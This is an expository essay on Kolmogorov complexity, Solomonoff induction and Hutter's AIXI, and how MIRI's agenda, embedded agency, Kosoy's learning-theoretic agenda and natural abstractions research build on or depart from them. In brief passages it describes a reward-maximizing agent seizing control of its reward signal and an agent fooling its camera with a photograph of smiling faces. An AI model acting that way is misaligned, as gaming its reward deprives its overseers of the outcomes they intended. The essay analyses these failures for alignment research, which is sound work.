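# Algorithmic information theory as common background in theoretical AI alignment

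## What are Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as the meeting of Alan Turing's theory of computation with Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon's theory measures how surprising a message is under a probability distribution over possible messages, whereas the algorithmic theory applies to a single string and needs no distribution. Ray Solomonoff (1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) arrived at the idea independently while working on induction, information and randomness, respectively.

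The theory also serves as background in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of the theoretical work there concerns ideal agents with unlimited computing power, because researchers can prove things about them. A standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 using algorithmic information theory. Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a string is, Solomonoff induction turns that measure into a method of prediction, and AIXI uses that method to choose actions. Researchers in several programs with quite different aims build on these ideas or argue against them. It is less clear whether they mean the same thing by them, or whether results proved in one program are useful in the others. We need the exact definitions to judge this.

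### Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer: a finite table of rules working on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program, including programs for other machines. Fix one universal machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

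$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p.

A string of 10,000 ones and a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses are both 10,000 bits long. The first is the opening example in Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008), where a loop that prints "1" ten thousand times produces it. Only the count in this program depends on the string's length, and the rest takes up a fixed number of bits. Written in binary, the count takes 14 bits for 10,000 ones and 20 bits for a million.

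The coin-toss string almost certainly has no such program. There are $2^{10000}$ strings of 10,000 bits but fewer than $2^{9980}$ programs shorter than 9,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^{20}$, about one in a million, has a complexity below 9,980. But a program can always contain the string literally and print it, which takes a little more than 10,000 bits because the program must also mark where the string ends. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, puts this overhead at twice the logarithm of the length plus a constant, which here is about 27 bits plus the constant. The random string's complexity is therefore almost certainly close to its length.

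A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them. Other strings fall in between. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, Grünwald and Vitányi's formula gives a complexity of about 0.47 bits per toss, or some 4,700 bits for a record of 10,000 tosses. A program can use the bias to compress the record, but it still has to encode the remaining randomness.

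Everything that follows requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. Bédard's proof of Kraft's inequality assigns to each program the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of length ℓ gets an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$, and because no program begins another, no two intervals overlap. Their widths therefore add up to at most 1, so if each program has the weight $2^{-\ell}$, the weights behave like probabilities.

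### The invariance theorem

K depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines, with complexities K₁ and K₂, there is a constant C such that for every string x

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

To prove this, suppose one machine runs LISP and the other runs Java. Someone can write a translator in LISP that runs any Java program. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So, for every x, the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality.

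The constant depends on the two machines and not on the string, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. If the translator takes 100,000 bits, the theorem puts no useful limit on how much the complexity of a 10,000-bit string can differ between the machines. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call the theory inherently asymptotic. The complexity of the first n digits of π grows like log n on every machine, but saying that a particular string has complexity 312 means little unless the machine is specified. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of machine matters in practice.

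### The universal prior

Solomonoff wanted to predict a sequence of bits, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, by giving the probability that each new bit will be 1 before it is seen. The Bayesian approach is to list hypotheses, give each a prior weight, and update the weights as data arrive, but it doesn't specify which hypotheses or prior weights to use. Solomonoff proposed using all the programs that could have generated the data as hypotheses and setting each program's prior weight according to its length.

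For this purpose the universal machine has to work on streams. It reads an endless tape of input bits and writes output bits as it goes, and it never takes back a bit that it has written. Now fill the input tape with fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p at the start of the tape is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that each extra bit of length halves the chance. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

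$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that anything may follow x. The sum includes only minimal programs, which have no shorter beginning that already makes U print x, so that nothing is counted twice. Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(xy)/M(x) to y coming next after x.

Suppose the data so far are "10" repeated fifty times. One program prints "10" forever, and another prints it fifty times and then switches to zeros. Both fit the data, but the second has to contain the number fifty and an instruction to switch. If that makes it 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first program's weight, so M gives much more probability to the first program's continuation. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, connects this weighting to two old maxims. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight,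 as Epicurus advised for explanations, and shorter programs keep more, as in Occam's razor.

There is a second way to write the same object, and most of the proofs use it. Let ν stand for a hypothesis in the form of a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string. Such a rule may describe a noisy source, such as a biased coin, as easily as a deterministic one. Let K(ν) be the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. Then M equals, up to a constant factor, the weighted average

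$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The rules in this average are semimeasures, and so is M. An ordinary probability measure ν gives the empty string probability 1 and splits the probability of each string exactly between its two continuations, so that ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x). Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of the two continuations may add up to less than ν(x). This happens with M because some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more, and their weight counts towards x but towards neither x0 nor x1.

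*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains the reason for the leak by comparison with ordinary functions. No algorithm can list all the computable functions that are defined everywhere. If one could, we could compute a new function whose value at i is one more than the value of the i-th function at i, and it would differ from every function on the list. This argument fails if functions may be undefined in places, because adding one to an undefined value leaves it undefined, and an algorithm can list this larger class. Computable probability measures have the same problem, and enlarging the class in the same way solves it. The semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below include one that covers all the others.

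"Covers" has an exact meaning here, and the word for it is domination. P dominates Q if P(x) is never smaller than some fixed positive constant times Q(x). M dominates every ν in the average:

$$M(x) \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

The inequality holds because every term in the sum defining ξ is positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. The constant c accounts for the difference between ξ and M.

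### What domination guarantees

Log-loss measures how well a predictor does. At each step, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that actually came. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right symbol, one bit if it gave that symbol a probability of one half, and ten bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Since M predicts that y will follow x with probability M(xy)/M(x), the product of its successive predictions telescopes, and its total log-loss on the first n symbols is $-\log_2 M(x_1 \ldots x_n)$.

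Now suppose the sequence is the output of a 1,000-bit program. The hypothesis ν that this program runs gives probability 1 to every beginning of the sequence. By domination, M gives every beginning a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$, up to the constant c. The total log-loss of M is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability, so it never exceeds about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. The formula with coin tosses gives the same result directly, because the program is one of the inputs that make U print the sequence and contributes $2^{-1000}$ at every length. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) contains the step in this form.

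On a binary sequence of complexity 1,000, a predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of one half loses a million bits over the first million symbols, while M loses at most about a thousand over the whole infinite sequence. M can therefore give the true next symbol a probability of one half or less no more than about a thousand times, since each such prediction adds at least one bit to the loss. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound in another form. The amounts by which M's probability for the right symbol falls short of 1 add up to at most K ln 2 over all time, or 693 for this sequence.

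The argument also works when the competitor is an imperfect predictor. Sterkenburg proves in one line that, on any sequence, M's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in the class by at most the negative logarithm of ν's weight, which here is K(ν) bits plus a constant. The bound holds wherever the data come from. If the data are incomputable and ν does badly, M may do badly too, but not much worse than ν.

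For data with randomness in them the right target is the true probability, since nobody can foresee a coin toss. Let a computable probability measure μ generate the sequence. Solomonoff's theorem, in Hutter's statement for binary sequences, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

where E is the average over sequences drawn from μ, $x_{<t}$ is the data before step t, and O(1) is a constant. The route is the same as before. Domination caps the expected extra loss of M over μ at about K(μ) bits, and the squared gap between two predictions is never more than half of the expected extra loss at that step, if one counts the loss in natural logarithms. For a source of complexity 1,000 the expected squared gaps add up to at most about 347 over an infinite future. An infinite sum of this kind can stay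 finite only if the gaps shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

Gács illustrates how much this covers with a sequence of decimal digits in which every second digit comes from π and the others are drawn uniformly at random. M's predictions tend to one tenth for each digit at the random positions and to certainty in the correct digit of π at the others, even though M is not given the interleaved structure in advance.

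The bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs, so a thousand bits of loss may fall early or, in part, very late. They follow from M's dominance, and any positive weights that add up to at most 1 would also give some finite bound for each source. Weighting by program length only determines how large each bound is. Sterkenburg uses this point to dispute the common claim that the theory justifies Occam's razor. He argues that M's universal reliability comes from its dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

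### In what sense M is uncomputable

Neither M nor K is computable. The proof for K resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables. Suppose a program could compute K. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above one million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print the string.

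*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is incomputable, using the guarantee that M's total loss on any computable sequence is bounded. If M were computable, a program could generate a sequence by working out at each step which symbol M favours and writing down the other one. M gives each symbol of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so its loss grows by at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so M's total loss on it must stay under a fixed bound, which is a contradiction. The same construction works for any computable predictor, so for each one there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

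Uncomputable objects differ, though, in how far out of reach they are. The three grades that matter here run from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What an algorithm can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value to any accuracy one asks for, after which the algorithm stops | The probability that a fair coin yields x |
| Lower semicomputable | Estimates that only rise and converge on the value, with no sign of how far they still have to go | M(x) |
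| Limit-computable | Estimates that converge on the value but may rise and fall on the way | M's probability for the next symbol |

Hutter's papers of the early 2000s use the words "enumerable" for lower semicomputable and "approximable" for limit-computable.

M(x) belongs in the second row because we can approach it from below without ever knowing how close we are. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever that program finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). We can't tell how much is still missing, since a program that has run for a trillion steps without printing x may print it on the next one. K(x) can be approximated in the same way, but from above. The estimate is the length of the shortest program for x found so far, which can only fall, and we can't tell in general whether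 a shorter program remains to be found. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this situation with a line from Barron and Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know".

M's predictions are one step further from computable than M itself. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio, M(xy)/M(x), and the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator keep rising during the computation, so the estimated ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter showed that no algorithm can approximate the predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives an easier proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed. We write ones until the algorithm confirms that M gives another one a probability above one half, then write a zero, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones must end, because M would learn a sequence that continued with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives a probability below one half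 to infinitely many of its symbols, which contradicts the guarantee that M learns every computable sequence.

That still leaves what Leike and Hutter call an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give an answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but one never learns whether it has. They propose this as the minimum for a useful ideal, because a model that ordinary computation cannot even approach is useless as a guide to practice. This minimum also explains why people accept the leak in M. Rescaling M into a proper probability measure keeps the predictions limit-computable, but M(x) itself no longer belongs in the second row. Removing the contribution of the programs that fall silent weakens computability further, and for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable.

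### AIXI

M predicts a sequence that its predictions do not affect. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extends M to an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Decision theory already prescribed choosing the action with the highest expected reward when the environment's probabilities are known. Hutter replaced those known probabilities with a universal prior.

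The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent produces an action $a_k$, and the environment answers with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. This goes on until the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

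The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter q stands for a program that acts as the environment, computing observations and rewards from the agent's actions. The last sum runs over all programs that would have produced exactly this history of observations and rewards, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in M. AIXI learns because programs that disagree with what has already happened drop out of this sum. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. The remaining symbols alternate between a sum, which averages over the observations and rewards the environment might return, and a maximum, which picks the best action given what it returned. They alternate because the agent sees each observation and reward before it chooses again. The arg max at the far left picks the first action of the best plan.

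For example, suppose that in the last cycle AIXI can go left or right, and only two programs fit the past. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The second is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 1 for right. The first program is 2 bits shorter, so it has four times the weight, and AIXI goes left. If the second program instead gave 5 for right, the weighted rewards would be 4 for left and 5 for right, and AIXI would go right even though the second program is less likely. In earlier cycles, AIXI makes the same comparison over every possible future up to m.

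The definition assumes, among other things, that the environment is computable, since the sum contains only programs. It still covers noisy environments, because a mixture of deterministic programs reproduces them. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, which uses a slightly wider class of environments, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that a Bayesian agent usually functions well only if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Later literature calls this condition realizability. They consider it a weak demand here because the class is so large.

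The second assumption, built into the notation, is that the agent is separate from its environment. The environment program q receives the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, and the two have no other connection. This program does not compute the agent, and nothing that happens in it can slow the agent down, damage it or alter its reasoning. Agent theorists call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded in" an unknown environment, but in the formula this means only that the two exchange signals. Both assumptions have drawn criticism.

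AIXI is also less computable than M. Hutter called its actions limit-computable in 2012, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that they are not when the future is infinite, rewards are discounted, and an action's value keeps its original definition. One cause is that when two actions are equally good, either will do, but in some cases no converging procedure can detect the tie. The other is that the original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent by changing the definition of value and requiring only that the agent come within any chosen small margin of the best. For a finite lifetime, as in the formula above, their bounds don't settle whether the exactly optimal agent is limit-computable.

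### The research programs that refer to these objects

Logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, concerns uncertainty about mathematics, which comes from a lack of computing time rather than a lack of data. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and no efficient trader betting against those probabilities can exploit it without limit.

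Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to do without the Cartesian boundary. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an agent uses a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one and plans for the worst case in the set.

The natural abstractions research program, started by John Wentworth, is based on the conjecture that very different learners, human or artificial, will learn many of the same high-level concepts. Its central formal object is the natural latent, a variable that contains all the information the parts of a dataset share, and only information that is present in every part.

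## Why do theories of agency start from AIXI?

No computer can run AIXI, and its definition ignores that real agents are part of the world they act on. Researchers who want to understand real agents often start from it anyway because they follow a method that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted for its work on AI alignment. They first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and only then look for a solution that a real computer could run.

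### Unlimited computing power first

The standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued correctly that a person was hidden inside it, but wrongly that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program can list every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game, and then work backwards from the final positions to find the best move now. The tree of moves is finite but far too large for a real computer to search. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

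Nobody could use Shannon's full search in practice, but it made clear what a chess computer has to do. The Alignment Forum entry *unbounded analysis* makes the general argument that if we can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we certainly can't solve it with less, and we probably don't yet understand what solving it would involve.

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) applies this to AI. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. Given enough computing power, we know how to score well by running a bounded version of AIXI that treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box.

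Suppose we have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The same method fails here. It can run a hypothesis to see which observations the hypothesis produces, but it can't find and count the carbon atoms inside. Nobody knows how to write a program that maximizes diamond, even for a computer that large, and MIRI chose to work on problems of this kind.

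AIXI is useful because it is completely specified, so researchers can state its faults exactly. One fault is that an agent maximizing a reward signal has a reason to seize control of the signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called AIXI "a central example throughout value alignment theory" (Yudkowsky 2015).

The comparison with chess is inexact because a large enough computer could search all of Shannon's tree, but no computer can finish the sum in AIXI's formula. The method also has known risks. Nobody can run an unbounded solution, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. A researcher can also accidentally assume away the hard part of a problem, such as how an agent can trust a more capable successor that it builds. If the agent can simulate its successor exactly, the question disappears, but only because we have made the agent larger than its successor. AIXI similarly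 avoids a difficulty by being larger than every environment it considers and outside all of them.

### MIRI's open problems

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's technical agenda. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. To state the problem that an agent faces, they argued, we need a set of possible worlds, a weighting over those worlds, and a rule for scoring the agent in each one. Solomonoff supplied all three for prediction: the computable worlds, the weighting by program length, and a score for how well the agent predicts its next observation. Hutter let the agent act and changed the score to total reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later turned this into a measure of the intelligence of an agent A:

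$$\Upsilon(A)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}R_q(A)$$

Here q is an environment program, as in AIXI's formula, and $R_q(A)$ is the total reward A collects in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from minor technicalities such as the arbitrary choice of a last cycle, AIXI scores highest.

Soares (2015) observed in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that if this measure captured what we want from a real agent, building general intelligence would be a matter of approximating AIXI. He gave two main reasons why the measure does not capture this.

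First, a real agent is part of its environment. Almost none of the programs in the sum describe a world that contains the agent, so the sum should include only those that do. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain a given agent, or of a simplicity weighting over such programs. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of naturalized induction. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't solve it. A predictor that considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn must itself take more than t steps per turn to run them all. Any world that contains the predictor must also take more than t steps per turn, so the predictor gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

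Soares's Heating Up game shows another effect of separating the agent from its environment. An agent can take one prize from a box, or it can crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box destroys all its prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. In Hutter's setting, the environment program receives only the agent's actions. The heat the agent gives off while computing is not an action, so no environment program in the sum describes this box.

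The second reason is that an agent receives rewards through its observations, while people care about what happens in the world. If a very capable agent is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces, it will probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. To avoid this, we would have to score the state of the world itself, which raises the diamond problem again. We would need to identify which parts of an arbitrary program represent atoms, even if the program models the world with quantum mechanics and contains nothing that exactly matches our idea of an atom. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification.

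These two problems belong to the first of the agenda's six topics, realistic world-models. Soares and Fallenstein do not present the other five as failures of AIXI:

- **Decision theory** starts from a deterministic agent that will in fact take only one action, and asks how to define what would have happened if it had taken another.
- **Logical uncertainty** concerns a reasoner who knows exactly how a complicated machine works but can't work out which chute the ball will come out of.
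- **Vingean reflection**, the problem of trusting a smarter successor, runs into Gödel's theorems.
- **Error tolerance** and **value specification** start from the mistakes that human designers make and the difficulty of writing down what they want.

AIXI therefore gave MIRI a precise way to state part of its agenda, but the rest has other origins. For years, even the claim that AIXI fails when it is inside its environment rested on examples. The Heating Up game shows that Hutter's class of environments is incomplete, but not that an agent like AIXI would act badly in that game. Cole Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof of the failure but could not find one (Wyeth 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*), and he went on to study the question with Hutter.

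### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganized MIRI's problems around the contrast between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Their example of the first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Their example of the second, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant present AIXI's formula as a good theory of agents like Alexei, and they want an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy. They call AIXI "a bit of a foil" but also an inspiration.

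They divide the problem of embedded agency into four subproblems, which they describe as entangled with one another.

| AIXI | An agent inside its world | Subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| The environment gives a definite response to every possible action | Only one action ever happens, and it is itself a fact about the world | Decision theory |
| The agent is larger than the environment and can consider every hypothesis in full | The agent can't hold even one complete model of its world | Embedded world-models |
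| The agent never changes | The agent can alter itself or build a successor, and needs the result to keep its goals | Robust delegation |
| The agent has no parts | The agent has parts, which may pursue goals of their own | Subsystem alignment |

The five-and-ten problem shows why the first row matters. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. AIXI would feed each action into its environment programs and compare the results. But an agent that is part of its environment may be able to predict its own choice. If it is certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten, so the expected value of taking the ten is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

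Using logic instead of probability can make things worse. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five earns more, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So P has a proof, and if the agent searches for long enough, it finds it and takes the five.

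The 2014 agenda gave decision theory its own starting point. "Embedded Agency" instead treats it as one of the things we lose when we put AIXI's agent inside its environment. This connects the open problems more closely, but Demski and Garrabrant call their work an informal survey. They use AIXI to explain what is missing, and their result about the five-and-ten problem comes from logic and does not depend on the universal prior.

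### What Kosoy says AIXI lacks

Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents in which researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists five key problems with it or with our understanding of it.

AIXI is uncomputable, while a real agent has to act with limited time and memory. Restricting the universal prior to programs that run quickly usually gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow. Efficient methods exist for some small models in which the world moves between a limited number of states. But these models can't describe a world as complicated as ours, most have no preference for simplicity, and they assume that the agent can undo any mistake.

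AIXI maximizes average reward across all computable environments, weighted by its prior. But an agent acts in only one environment, and a good average doesn't guarantee that it will do well there. Learning theorists therefore look for a bound on regret, the difference between the reward that the best strategy for the actual environment would have earned and the reward that the agent earned. A useful bound holds in every environment under consideration and grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

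Traps make such a bound impossible. Kosoy calls an irreversible change in the environment a trap, and her example has two environments and two actions. Suppose that in environment 1, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 at every step, action B leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and neither state has an exit. In environment 2, the two actions are swapped. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is pT in environment 1 and (1 − p)T in environment 2. These add up to T, so in at least one environment the regret is T/2 or more, however long the agent runs. AIXI chooses the action that is better in whichever environment has more weight. If that is the wrong environment, AIXI gets a reward of 0 at every step and can't use what it has learned, because the state has no exit.

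Solomonoff induction does not face this difficulty because its predictions do not affect the next symbol, so a wrong prediction adds some loss but does no further damage. Adding actions to the universal prior therefore gives up the guarantee that made the prior attractive for prediction. Kosoy attributes this to how we define the guarantee rather than to AIXI, since no agent could do better in both of her environments. Ruling out traps is not enough, because an environment can still withhold its reward until the agent enters a long password.

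A third difficulty with guarantees may lie in the agent itself. An agent with limited computing power can consider only environments it can simulate, and the real world is not one of them. This violates realizability, the condition that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Realizability can fail for AIXI too, because a world that contains a second AIXI is not computable. Proposed remedies such as reflective oracles place special conditions on all the agents involved.

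AIXI's rewards depend on what it observes, but an agent might care about how many people have malaria, which it never sees directly. One way around this is to assign each history of observations the expected value of the world given that history. Kosoy objects that this expectation averages over many possible universes, so a guarantee about the average need not hold in the actual one. The approach also gives agents with different sensors preferences over different things, so we can't define what it would mean for them to want the same outcome.

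AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that turns the agent's actions into its observations. Physicists judge a theory by its equations for particles and fields, which would be much more complicated if rewritten as equations for the colours on one person's retina. In AIXI, a hypothesis about physics must also include bridge rules, which translate its description of the world into the agent's observations.

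**Recognizing agents in the world.** AIXI's definition describes an ideal agent once we have chosen a universal machine and a reward. We also want to know which physical systems are agents and what they want, for example so that an AI could learn human values by observing people. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is a first attempt, but Kosoy points out that it depends on the choice of universal machine, with no useful bound like the one the invariance theorem gives for Kolmogorov complexity. Another obstacle is that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on such grounds that we can't infer preferences from behaviour alone, but Kosoy disagrees.

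The values and viewpoint items on this list are close to ontology identification and naturalized induction, respectively. The demand for guarantees comes from learning theory and has no direct equivalent among MIRI's problems. Kosoy does not count AIXI's use of expected utility to choose plans as a key problem. She argues that the theorems behind expected utility are good evidence for it, and that the large body of work built on it is even better evidence.

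### Which gap each research program tries to fill

Logical induction addresses logical uncertainty, which AIXI never faces because its formula uses the outputs of all programs, with no limit on computation. An agent smaller than its world has to reason about computations that it can't finish. Soares suggested that a version of Solomonoff induction that could handle such uncertainty might work for an agent inside its environment, although no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed in 2015.

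Infra-Bayesianism addresses the failure of realizability by letting an agent use a set of probability distributions to describe a world too complicated for it to simulate. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also tries to remove the agent's privileged viewpoint. Both are part of Kosoy's agenda, which she says started from AIXI.

Work on natural abstractions did not start from AIXI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says he began with bacteria and financial markets. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing goals, but their mathematical models contain only chemical quantities that change over time. He wanted a way to derive the goals from such a model. With markets, he started from theorems that seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit must maximize some expected utility. Economists had already shown that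 even an ideal market need not do so. Suppose a market's traders hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. They might then exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which traders became rich in between.

Daniel Filan, interviewing Wentworth, asked whether it would be better to study ideal agents directly, since a very powerful AI may resemble them more than it resembles a bacterium. Wentworth answered that he also wants a theory of the ideal case, but that researchers have to study real agents to learn what the ideal looks like. If real agents don't fit the theory, that strongly suggests the theory is wrong. His method is therefore the reverse of MIRI's. He also thinks markets should lead us to revise the expected-utility theorems, which support a part of AIXI that Kosoy keeps.

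The connection with AIXI came through embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth claimed that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. Abstraction here means discarding information about a system, such as the positions of the particles in a gas, while keeping what is needed for prediction. He offered the claim as an intuition and said he was not trying to prove it. His sequence *Abstraction 2020* is described as research toward a theory of abstraction "suitable for embedded agency". The formal tools appear to have come from probability theory, since the interview covers information at a distance and maximum-entropy distributions, and we can define both without program length. Natural abstractions may still help with a gap in AIXI. If different learners form the same concepts, the concept of diamond should be somewhere in any good model of our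 world, which is what ontology identification requires.

### Three tests for a shared reference point

Theories of agency can agree on what AIXI lacks without each of them using AIXI. Kosoy argues that a theory can help even if nobody calculates with it, because it gives people the right words. For example, an engineer who understands heat, work and temperature reasons better about engines. But those words are useful because each has an exact meaning and known laws relate them. The following tests distinguish a shared reference point with this kind of precision from a shared vocabulary.

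1. **The research programs use the same formal object.** This means Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior or AIXI as defined, or something that researchers have proved equivalent. General talk of simplicity or ideal agents does not count.
2. **They state theorems about it.** The argument about traps passes, because it rules out a regret bound for AIXI and anyone can check the steps. The story of Alexei and Emmy does not, although it explains the problem well.
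3. **Results carry over from one research program to another.** A theorem about the universal prior from work on logical induction would pass if someone used it to prove or refute a claim about infra-Bayesian agents. It would not be enough for both groups to cite Hutter in their introductions.

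## What does logical induction prove about Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction handles uncertainty about which program generates the data, but its definition uses the output of every program. Mathematicians are also uncertain about statements such as the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart. No observation of the outside world will settle it, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) admit in *Logical Induction* that they were tempted to raise their confidence in it when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are within a fixed distance of each other.

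Logical uncertainty is one of the topics on MIRI's agenda. For example, we may know exactly how to find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and be unsure only because we haven't done the calculation.

Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Some philosophers have proposed applying the rule only after someone proves the implication, but this leaves open which probabilities to use before then.

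### Why conditioning M on arithmetic fails

We could use the universal prior M to assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. If we number the sentences and let the i-th bit of a sequence be 1 if the i-th sentence is true, an infinite sequence of bits assigns a truth value to every sentence. Each day we could condition M on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and read off the probability of any sentence.

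This fails because the weight that M gives to the surviving sequences shrinks to zero. The conditional probability of a sentence is a ratio, and if its numerator and denominator both tend to zero, the ratio need not converge.

No program can print a complete and consistent list of truth values for arithmetic, but this fact alone is not enough. M also covers programs that copy random input bits to their output, so it gives positive weight to some sets that contain no computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a stronger argument that uses a simpler kind of list.

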